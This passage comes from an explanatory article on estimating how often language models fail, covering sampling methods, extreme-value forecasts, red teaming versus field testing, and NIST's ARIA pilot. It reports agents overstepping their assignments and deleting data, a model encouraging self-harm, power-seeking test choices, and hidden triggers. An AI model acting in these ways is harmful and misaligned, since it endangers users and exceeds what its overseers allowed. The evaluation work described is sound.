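Angell and colleagues checked the method against their repeated-sampling experiment, which drew 10,000 samples per request from five downloadable models. The weighted estimates generally agreed with those results while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For a p(x) of about one in 10,000, 500 samples were enough, whereas 500 responses from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no failures. The method also worked on flattery and invented facts, which Angell and colleagues tested on two of the models with 20 harmless but leading questions for each.

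The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 samples had produced no harmful response, so it didn't test the smallest estimates. One of these was a 5 in a trillion chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would respond harmfully to a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. The highest estimate among 25 rewordings of that request was 0.15%, so even a precise estimate applies to only one wording.

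The method requires access to the model's internal parameters, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. The grader's mistakes also affect the estimate. If the grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the original model's harmless responses, the weighted estimate for a request that never causes a failure will on average be about one in 10,000. Drawing more failures doesn't remove this error, because the weighting restores the original mix of responses, including those the grader gets wrong.

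### Events as rare as one in a billion

Angell and colleagues need examples of the behaviour to build their steered model, and these are hard to collect if the behaviour is extremely rare. Yang and colleagues developed a method called Iterative Unalignment that doesn't need them. They train a copy of the model to produce the behaviour more often, using a related signal they can measure before the behaviour has ever occurred. If the behaviour were an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, for example, the signal could be the probability that the agent writes a delete command. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original.

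Yang and colleagues tested the method on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They chose more than 300 events whose probabilities they could estimate independently, including whether a particular token appeared in the output. Some of the events had probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the token events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even counting the computation used to train the copy.

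The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2 per estimate, 95% of estimates for events this rare were within about a factor of 16 of the true probability, which is accurate enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. It is an open question whether the method would work as well for a harmful action by a large commercial agent.

The precision depends on how often the altered model fails and on how evenly it raises the probability of different failures. Let r be the share of its responses that are failures, N the number of responses drawn, and v a measure of unevenness that is zero if every failing response became more likely by the same factor. The standard error, as a fraction of the true probability, is

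√((1 − r + v) / (r · N))

With r = 0.25, N = 1,000 and v = 0, this is about 5%. With v = 100, it is 63%, although the altered model fails just as often. An altered model that fails often but in only one way can therefore give a worse estimate than one that fails less often but in more varied ways.

Long responses make this problem worse because the differences in token probability multiply. If the altered model gives each token of a 100-token response 10% less probability than the original does, the response has a weight of (1/0.9)¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000. If that response is a failure, it may contribute a lot to the true probability of failure but never appear in the sample. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights in a sample can look stable for this reason, so stable weights don't prove that the search has covered all the important failures.

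Other methods sample without training an altered copy of the model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a score to guide repeated changes to sampled responses. Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events with known probabilities below about one in 100,000, and it found none of them.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only text written by the original model. They start many responses at once, give each a weight, and pause them at intervals. At each pause, they group the unfinished responses by how likely each seems to end in a failure, copy some of the likelier ones, and drop some of the others. They adjust the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. For example, if a group's only response has a weight of 0.01 and they replace it with ten copies, each copy gets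 a weight of 0.001. If two of those copies end in a failure, the two together add 0.002 to the estimated failure rate.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average over many runs, however they form the groups. Bad groups only make the method less efficient. But a single run could easily miss a failure whose opening sentences look harmless, because the method would make few extra copies of such responses. Liu and colleagues can reuse the same responses if they later change the definition of a failure, whereas an altered model built for the old definition might rarely produce the newly included failures.

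### Transluce's lower bound

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, instead estimates a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's responses show a behaviour described in plain language. Its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page calls this the propensity bound. The lab trains AI agents to write realistic prompts that bring out the behaviour, and has tested them on open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

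If someone finds three different harmful responses to a prompt, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.01%, 0.02% and 0.03%, then the total probability of a harmful response to that prompt, p(x), is at least 0.06%. It could be much higher, because there may be other harmful responses that nobody has found. Even a tiny lower bound therefore doesn't show that the failure is rare on that prompt.

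Transluce mainly uses the bound to guide its search. An agent that gets a reward only when the behaviour occurs learns very little if the behaviour almost never occurs. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Schwettmann says that the bound, which uses responses drawn from a separate model, provides a smoother reward. In one case, an agent wrote a message as an anxious, depressed user, and a Qwen model encouraged the user to injure themselves. Schwettmann says that these techniques don't show how likely such situations are in the real world. Transluce would need data from real users, or a realistic simulation of them, to estimate that.

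### Forecasting from the worst queries in a test

Jones and colleagues try to predict failures that a test is too small to show. They measure p(x) for each of m test queries and use the highest values to forecast the highest p(x) among a much larger number of queries, n. They first convert each probability into a score:

score = −log(−log p(x))

The logarithms are natural. The score rises with p(x) and spreads out very small probabilities, so a probability of one in a million scores −2.63 and one in 10,000 scores −2.22.

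Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S(t) is the share of queries with a score above t, then for large t

log S(t) ≈ a · t + b

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they find the score that a share of 1/n should exceed, which is −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back into a probability.

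Suppose that the line gives a highest p(x) of one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then raises the score by about 0.41:

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
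| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

A developer who sent each of 1,000 test queries once would probably see no failure. But under this forecast, the worst of a million queries would cause a failure about once every 15 times someone sent it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability that the tested model would give one particular harmful sentence, rather than sampling its responses. This takes much less computation but leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

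Misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of settings, with as few as 100 test queries, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error there was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time, which is a good reason to concentrate on the highest scores.

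In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. Their forecasts of whether the highest p(x) would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time. They also tested the method on misaligned choices, such as seeking power, by varying the instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job. Those forecasts were fairly accurate too, but they came from artificial multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it isn't given options to choose from.

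The highest p(x) measures neither prevalence nor the chance that at least one user meets a failure. Jones and colleagues forecast that chance by drawing values of p(x) from the test results and the fitted line, then combining them with the product formula for repeated tries. With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

All of these forecasts assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. In the experiments they did, because the same model wrote both sets from the same instructions. Real attackers adjust their queries to the model, and ordinary users find new things to do with it. Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast with their weighted estimates and found it reliable, but they had randomly split 25 rewordings of each request between the test set and the forecast set. Most of the supposedly unseen queries were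 therefore new wordings of requests already in the test set.

The forecast also depends on the straight line continuing beyond the range tested. Jones and colleagues extended it by at most a factor of 1,000, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would extend it by a factor of a million. Suppose one query in a billion contains a secret trigger that always causes a failure, while every other query follows the line in the table. The ten highest scores among 1,000 test queries would almost certainly be the same with or without the trigger, so the forecast would be the same too.

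Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure p(x) after release and refitting the line to the queries people actually send. This would help with gradual changes in use and might give a developer a warning before the first serious failure, but it wouldn't help with a trigger that nobody has sent yet.

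## Choosing an evaluation method for the question at hand

The right evaluation method depends on the decision the result has to inform. An engineer who wants to fix a chatbot's weaknesses needs examples of them, while a hospital deciding whether to let patients use the same chatbot needs to know how often it gives bad advice.

Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars face the same choice. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, divide the work into three tasks. Take a system that must never let two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time:

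- Falsification means finding any conditions that lead to such a near miss.
- Most-likely failure analysis means finding, among all the conditions that lead to a near miss, the ones most likely to occur in flight.
- Failure probability estimation means working out how often near misses happen.

For a language model, falsification means searching for any input x with a high enough chance of failure, p(x), to produce one. Most-likely failure analysis means searching for the x with the largest D(x) · p(x), where D(x) is the share of real use that x makes up. Failure probability estimation measures prevalence, or how common failures are in real use. Corso and colleagues recommend falsification for discovering unknown kinds of failure, and consider probability estimates important for acceptance and certification.

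An ordinary attack is falsification, which looks for any failure, but a search program can also look for likely ones. Corso and colleagues describe a search that first moves toward a failure and, once it finds one, looks for more likely conditions that also produce a failure. A red team could similarly find prompts that work and then favor those that resemble real queries. It would have to compare kinds of request rather than exact wordings. Even then, the result would only be a lower limit on how often users meet a failure. If the most common kind of failure occurs five times per million queries, all the other kinds together might add hundreds more.

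*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that a search used to estimate the failure probability also finds individual failures and can identify the most likely ones. The estimate requires a good model of the conditions the system will meet. Nobody has a complete model of those conditions for a chatbot, so evaluators usually have to decide which claim they most need to support.

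| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Wording the evidence permits |
|---|---|---|
| The failure can happen | One confirmed success in any test | "This prompt caused the failure in 12 of 20 tries." |
| An attacker with a given budget probably can't cause it | Adaptive attacks within that budget, also tried on planted failures | "We spent $50,000 and found no failure. The same search found 16 of 20 planted ones." |
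| Users meet it at a certain rate | A random sample of real use and a grader with known error rates | "We found 100 failures in a million conversations from May, so the rate was probably 81 to 122 per million." |
| It is rarer than a certain rate | A random sample with no failures | "We found none in 10,000 random conversations, so we are 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000." |
| A new model will fail more often | Recent conversations replayed with the new model | "We forecast a rise from 25 to 40 per 100,000 if people use it in the same way." |
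| A very rare failure has a certain rate | A search with known sampling weights | "We estimate 5 per million, if our search covered every important trigger." |
| It can't happen | A proof for all permitted inputs, or software that blocks it | "The agent has no permission to delete files in this folder." |

### Whether hunting for bugs improves reliability

Developers also test systems to improve them. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, compared two ways of doing this. In debug testing, testers choose inputs they expect to cause failures. In operational testing, they draw inputs in the same proportions as real use. Whenever a test fails, the developers fix the bug. The better method leaves the program with the lower failure rate in use.

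Let qᵢ be the share of real use that runs into bug i, and let dᵢ be the chance that one debug test runs into it. If every fix works completely and causes no new bugs, the expected failure rate after T tests is

Σ qᵢ · (1 − dᵢ)^T for debug testing, and

Σ qᵢ · (1 − qᵢ)^T for operational testing.

The chance that all T tests miss a bug is the chance that one test misses it, raised to the power T. In operational testing, the bugs that cause the most failures are also the easiest to find, but in debug testing, a bug's chance of discovery may be unrelated to how often users run into it.

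Here are three invented programs after 1,000 tests of either kind. Each attack has a 0.5% chance of hitting any given one of the 100 smaller bugs.

| Bugs in the program | Failures per million uses at first | After debug testing | After operational testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common bug that only 1 in 100,000 attacks hits, and 100 obscure ones | 1,010 | 990 | 378 |
| The same bugs, but 1 in 100 attacks hits the common one | 1,010 | 0.1 | 378 |
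| 100 bugs of equal size | 1,000 | 7 | 990 |

In the program where attacks seldom hit the common bug, that bug causes 1,000 failures per million uses and each obscure bug causes 0.1. The attackers would find about 99 bugs, but users would hardly notice a difference after the developers fixed them all. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare". Redwood Research's injury classifier may have been a real case, since training on the failures that contractors found did not reduce the failure rate on random text.

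Attacks do far better if they are reasonably likely to hit the common bug, or if the failures are spread across many bugs of similar size. With 100 bugs of equal size, 1,000 tests on typical use would find only about one of them.

Testers can find more failures and still be less likely to reach a reliability target. Frankl and colleagues consider a program with one bug that affects 1% of uses and five that affect 0.1% each. To cut the failure rate from 1.5% to 1% or less, the developers must fix either the large bug or all five small ones. Suppose they have six tests. Debug testers aim one test at each bug, with a 50% chance of finding each small one and a 1% chance of finding the large one. They find at least one bug 97% of the time but reach the target only 4.1% of the time. Operational testers find at least one bug 8.7% of the time but reach the target 5.8% of the time, because all six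 of their tests have a chance of finding the large bug.

The assumption that fixes work perfectly is doubtful for language models. Developers often respond to a jailbreak with more training or a new filter, which may stop a whole family of prompts or only the wording that the red team used. The fix may also make the model refuse harmless requests.

Frankl and colleagues conclude that when failures are so rare that tests of typical use would almost never produce one, only debug testing offers some hope of improving the program further. But developers couldn't use it to confirm the improvement, because they would know that they had fixed some bugs but not how much of the failure rate those bugs had caused.

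### When one failure is enough to act on

Frankl and colleagues leave out the severity of failures and the cost of fixing them, though they note that their results could apply separately to each level of severity. A developer has to consider both. Let n be the number of uses in a year, L the average damage from one failure, and C the yearly cost of a repair, including the inconvenience to legitimate users. If the repair would lower the prevalence from P to P′, it is worth making, on average, when

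n · (P − P′) · L > C

One successful attack is enough to justify a repair if the repair would be worthwhile at every plausible rate of failure in ordinary use. Suppose a $50,000 repair would stop a jailbreak that could lead to a billion dollars of damage. The repair pays for itself if there is more than a one in 20,000 chance that somebody would otherwise use the jailbreak successfully, and the developer can decide that without measuring the rate in ordinary use. If the jailbreak only makes the model swear, and each case does a dollar of damage, the repair would have to prevent 50,000 cases to pay for itself, so the developer would need to know the rate first.

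In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) similarly advise organisations to rank a red team's findings by risk, and say that organisations don't have to address them all. They also recommend checking that a fix hasn't caused new problems.

The next three cases are invented. In each, a developer has 1,000 hours of expert time to spend on one kind of failure in a service that handles 100 million conversations a day.

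### Bad advice to distressed users

Suppose a model has 100 million conversations a day, one in 1,000 of them is with somebody in distress, and the model gives bad advice in 1% of those. Then 1,000 people a day get bad advice without trying to make the model fail. The developer needs to know how often this happens and which situations cause the most failures, so most of the evaluation budget should go to studying real conversations.

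Reading conversations at random would waste the experts' time. At ten an hour, they could read 10,000 in 1,000 hours, but only about ten would involve distress, and the experts would have only a 10% chance of seeing any bad advice. The developer could instead use software to pick out conversations that seem to involve distress, and sample from those. In 700 hours, the experts could read 7,000 of them and would find about 70 cases of bad advice, enough to put the rate in these conversations between roughly 0.8% and 1.3%.

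The software will miss people who don't say how they feel. The experts could spend another 200 hours skimming 20,000 of the remaining conversations. If the software had missed half of the people in distress, the experts would find about ten of those it missed.

Some people object that representative samples give false comfort about rare disasters, and this one could. Even if none of the 7,000 conversations showed the model encouraging suicide, the rate could be as high as 3 in 7,000 by the rule of three. At 100,000 such conversations a day, that rate would affect about 43 people daily. Reporting the limit as a number of people makes it harder to mistake a sample with no failures for proof that the model is safe.

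Testers should therefore spend the last 100 hours deliberately searching for failures by playing distressed users in long conversations. If the model encourages suicide in a believable conversation, the developer should act without waiting to estimate how often this happens.

### Help with a weapon for a determined attacker

Perhaps 20 people a year seriously try to get the model's help with a biological weapon. Their conversations are so rare among 36.5 billion others that the developer would learn almost nothing about them from a random sample. They can also reword their requests and try again for months. The developer therefore needs to find out whether a skilled and patient person can get an answer that really helps.

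The developer might spend 800 hours on adaptive attacks, with specialists judging whether the answers would help someone build a weapon. Another 100 hours could go to measuring how often the search finds planted failures, and the rest to conversations flagged by the company's misuse monitors. One confirmed answer that gives real help is enough to act on.

Choosing the repair still requires data on ordinary use. A new filter that wrongly blocks one conversation in 1,000 would interrupt 100,000 conversations a day, many of them with students, doctors and chemists. The developer can estimate the rate of wrongful blocks with little work by running the filter on a random sample of traffic without actually blocking anything. In 100,000 conversations it would flag about 100, and the experts would need to read only those.

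### An agent that deletes data

Suppose some of the service's users also have agents carry out a million tasks a day, and in two of them the agent deletes something its user wanted to keep. A random sample would need 1.5 million tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one such case. But while someone has to read bad advice to recognise it, a deletion leaves a record, so software can list every delete command and the experts can check the suspicious ones.

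Agents sometimes overstep during ordinary work. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) gave 200 agents built on nine models the same 18 tasks in a virtual environment. In 18% of the 3,600 task runs, the agent went beyond its assignment without being told to, for example by opening something outside the task folder. Jiang and Colditz warn that deployed agents may behave differently. Only 72 of the agents ever overstepped. If each agent had had an 18% chance in every task, about 194 would have done so at least once, so the agents differed greatly in how likely they were to overstep. A developer who tests only a few agents could therefore get a misleading rate, even with many tasks.

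In this case, the cost of repair may be enough to decide what to do before anyone has measured the rate. If the system keeps deleted files for 30 days, users can recover them whether the cause was a mistake or a planted instruction, and the developer pays mainly for storage. Asking users to confirm every deletion would be simpler, but if one task in 100 involves a deletion, it would interrupt users at least 10,000 times a day to prevent two losses, and many of them would probably confirm without reading.

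So the developer might spend 400 hours building the recovery system, 300 attacking it in a sandbox, and 300 on the logs. The attackers should find out whether an agent can also delete the stored copies. If it can, that one failure is enough to act on, because a loss would again be permanent.

Future use may not resemble past use, which is a serious objection to relying on the logs. OpenAI names major product changes, new tools, world events and seasonal shifts as possible causes. Suppose agents can change a database in 1% of today's tasks, and lose data in 100 per million of those tasks and one per million of the others. The overall rate of data loss is about two per million. If the share of tasks with database access rises to 20%, it rises to about 21 per million, although the model hasn't changed.

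Evaluators can prepare for such changes by reporting a separate failure rate for each kind of task, so that anyone can recalculate the average when the mix of tasks changes. Separate rates don't cover uses that nobody has thought of yet, but the developer can look for those failures by releasing the product to a small share of users first and continuing to count. Majumdar and colleagues also argue that monitoring has to continue long after red teaming ends.

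### Evaluation without access to the logs

Outside evaluators usually have no usage data, which is a good reason for them to concentrate on attacks. The lack of data hardly matters in the weapon case, where the question is what an attacker can reach, but it matters much more for distressed users. Public collections such as WildChat are a partial substitute. Incident reports are not, because, as Jiang and Colditz point out, rates can't be calculated from them without knowing how many users or agents could have had such an incident.

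An outsider who finds a failure can still help estimate its rate by describing the whole family of prompts that cause it and asking the company how many real queries belong to that family. Evaluators can also run a field test, recruiting people to use the system normally and observing what happens. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) recommend red teaming to identify failures and field testing to determine their extent in regular use. A proper field test is expensive, since they envisage hundreds or thousands of people, several sessions for each, and the safeguards required for research on human subjects.

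The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried combining these methods in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set out three kinds of testing: model testing to confirm what a system can do, red teaming to put it under stress, and field testing to see how people use it. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot.

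The applications had harmless jobs that stood in for more dangerous ones. One job was to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, which represented protecting private or dangerous information. The others were to plan meals that fit a person's diet and trips without inventing facts. NIST (2025) counted either releasing forbidden information or withholding permitted information as a violation.

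Each kind of testing used different inputs. Model testing used a short script, with eight prompts for the meal planner. NIST told red teamers to break the rules, for instance by getting the travel planner to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers' only instruction was to chat until they had the information they needed. Experts then annotated the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

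NIST published example scores for three combinations of application and task, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means more risk. The overall scores also cover faults such as irrelevant or outdated information.

| Application and score | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner, overall | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Travel planner, rule violations | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
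| Television guide, overall | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Television guide, rule violations | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planner, overall | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |
| Meal planner, rule violations | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

For rule violations, red teaming gave a higher score than field testing in all three cases, as expected when testers are trying to cause them. But red teaming gave the highest overall score only for the travel planner. The television guide got its worst score in field testing, mainly because users found it unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. Their answers about spoilers gave the lowest possible risk score, so a test that looked only for leaked plots would have missed what bothered them most.

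The meal planner did worst on the scripted prompts. Each application's overall risk score is the highest of its three test scores, so the scripted prompts alone determined the meal planner's result. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, suggest that users may have overlooked problems that the annotators noticed, that the model may handle single automated prompts badly, or that the script may not reflect how people plan meals. They also point out that these high risk scores came from small samples.

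None of these scores is a failure rate. Greenberg and colleagues warn against using them to rank models, because the pilot's method doesn't yet account for measurement uncertainty. NIST also reports that the annotators' calibrated judgements included 49 rule violations and 218 cases without one, which is a violation rate of 18%. That rate combines the different kinds of testing, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users would meet a violation either.

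When NIST introduced the programme, it said field testing was meant to show "whether, how often, and for whom" a system helps or harms people. The pilot was too small to show how often, because Greenberg and colleagues had questionnaires from only 19 field testers, compared with 51 red teamers. Even if those 19 had been a random sample of users and none had met a particular failure, up to about 15% of all users could still meet it.

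NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026. It has also drafted a more general framework, TEVV-Athlon, which UMBC (2026) describes as a four-stage method for designing tests around a particular system's real-world risks and objectives. The public could comment on the draft until 6 October 2026.
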